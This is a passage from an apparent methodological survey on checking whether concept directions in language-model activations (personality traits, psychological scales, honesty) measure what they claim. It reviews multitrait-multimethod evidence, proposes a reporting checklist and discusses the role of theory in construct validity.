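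*EviDial* (2026), a paper on predicting depression, treated nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom across protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms within a protocol. Subtracting each participant's average lowered these to 0.62 and −0.07. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because subtracting a common average pushes the correlations between the remaining values towards negative, as it does with trait directions.

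Cosines between text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector, have a high baseline. *semanticfa* (2026) reports cosines of 0.39 to 0.94 among 50 Big Five questionnaire items, with clear grouping only among some of the items for neuroticism. A cosine of 0.4 between two items for the same trait would be among the lowest of these. *Evaluating the construct validity of text embeddings with application to survey questions* uses differences between cosines instead, which removes a baseline that all pairs share.

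### What exists for activation directions

No full matrix for activation directions seems to have been published by late 2026, but several studies contain parts of one.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether directions for 16 psychological scales, such as loneliness and empathic concern, are related to one another as people's scores are. For each scale, they gave a model system prompts listing a person's questionnaire answers, with the answers on that scale set to the maximum or the minimum and the rest randomised. They used the mean difference in activations between the two settings as the direction. They compared the 120 cosines between pairs of directions with the corresponding correlations between the scores of 272 Taiwanese students.

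The two patterns correlated at 0.66 in a 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model and at 0.14 or less in all seven base models. This comparison resembles a test of the fourth rule, with people as the second method. But the study extracted these directions with only one procedure, so it has no same-concept agreement to compare with the other correlations. The directions were also unreliable in the smaller models, so a correlation near 0 there may only reflect noise.

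*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared directions for the Big Five personality traits taken from different token positions. Directions from linear regression agreed reasonably well across positions for the same trait and overlapped little between traits. Directions of highest variance were nearly perpendicular across positions and tended to align across traits, much as in the failing table. The regression result is only a modest success, because changing the token position is a small change of method.

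Other studies fill in only one part of the table. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports cosines among five trait directions from one method. Making all five perpendicular weakened steering considerably, so the paper did this only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. *BACH-V* (2026) also uses one method, applying a probe for each human value to texts about every value. Venkatesh and Kurapath used two extractors on five traits, which is the right layout for a matrix, but both extractors used the same 50 prompt pairs per trait.

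Hunter and colleagues compared how traits group together in behaviour and in activations. The traits formed six factors in the behavioural tests, but only one of these, empathy, also appeared among the fine-tuning directions more clearly than chance would predict.

### A reporting checklist

Li and colleagues, in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose that anyone who measures a social concept from text should publish a "Validity Card" with the evidence for the measure. A similar card for a concept direction would include:

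1. A definition of the concept, its neighbours, and the expected correlation with each, all written before extraction.
2. For every method, the dataset, writers, labellers, framing, extractor, layer and token, and anything that two methods share.
3. The texts that the directions scored, with the number in each combination of concepts.
4. The similarity measure, the data behind its covariance, and any centring.
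5. The whole matrix without corrections, with reliabilities, how the researchers estimated them, and intervals.
6. Extra rows for a random direction and one from shuffled labels.
7. The average and absolute shifts under edits that change only a neighbour, next to those for placebo edits.
8. The number of layers, penalties and prompts that the researchers tried, and how they chose among them.
9. The exact model checkpoint, and the results from a second model.
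10. The intended use, since an alarm for one model needs less evidence than a measure of honesty.

### Does a matrix need a theory?

The passing matrix shows that three quantities are distinguishable and that each appears under two methods. It doesn't show that one of them is honesty, because every number would stay the same if we renamed that direction "caution".

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. It follows Cronbach and Meehl in holding that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observations. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. A correlation therefore counts for or against a measure only when a theory predicts its size. In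 the human data that *ActTraitBench* (2026) uses as a baseline, extraversion and neuroticism correlate at −0.44, so a measure that made them independent would be wrong.

Campbell and Fiske anticipated part of this objection. They designed the matrix for fields with little theory, and argued that researchers must check their measures before using them to test a theory. Suppose a theory predicts that A correlates with B but not with C. A researcher who measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behaviour may confirm the prediction only because A and B share a method.

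Researchers studying concept directions have one advantage over psychologists. They can write texts in which honesty, compliance and valence vary independently, so they know which correlations to expect if each score measures only its own concept. But they still need a theory to label the texts, for instance to decide whether a reply that is literally true but misleading counts as honest.

A theory also doesn't settle what to do when the data disagree with it, because either the measure or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben suggests doubting the measure first, and starting from theories of human psychology so that words keep their ordinary meaning. In the base models that Hsu and colleagues tested, the directions did not follow the human pattern, which could mean that the directions were poor or that base models organise these traits differently. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama base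 model, probes trained to predict the students' answers produced correlations that matched the human pattern at 0.82, while the mean-difference directions gave −0.06. This suggests, but only weakly, that the directions were poor, because the probes could have picked up the human pattern from the students' answers.
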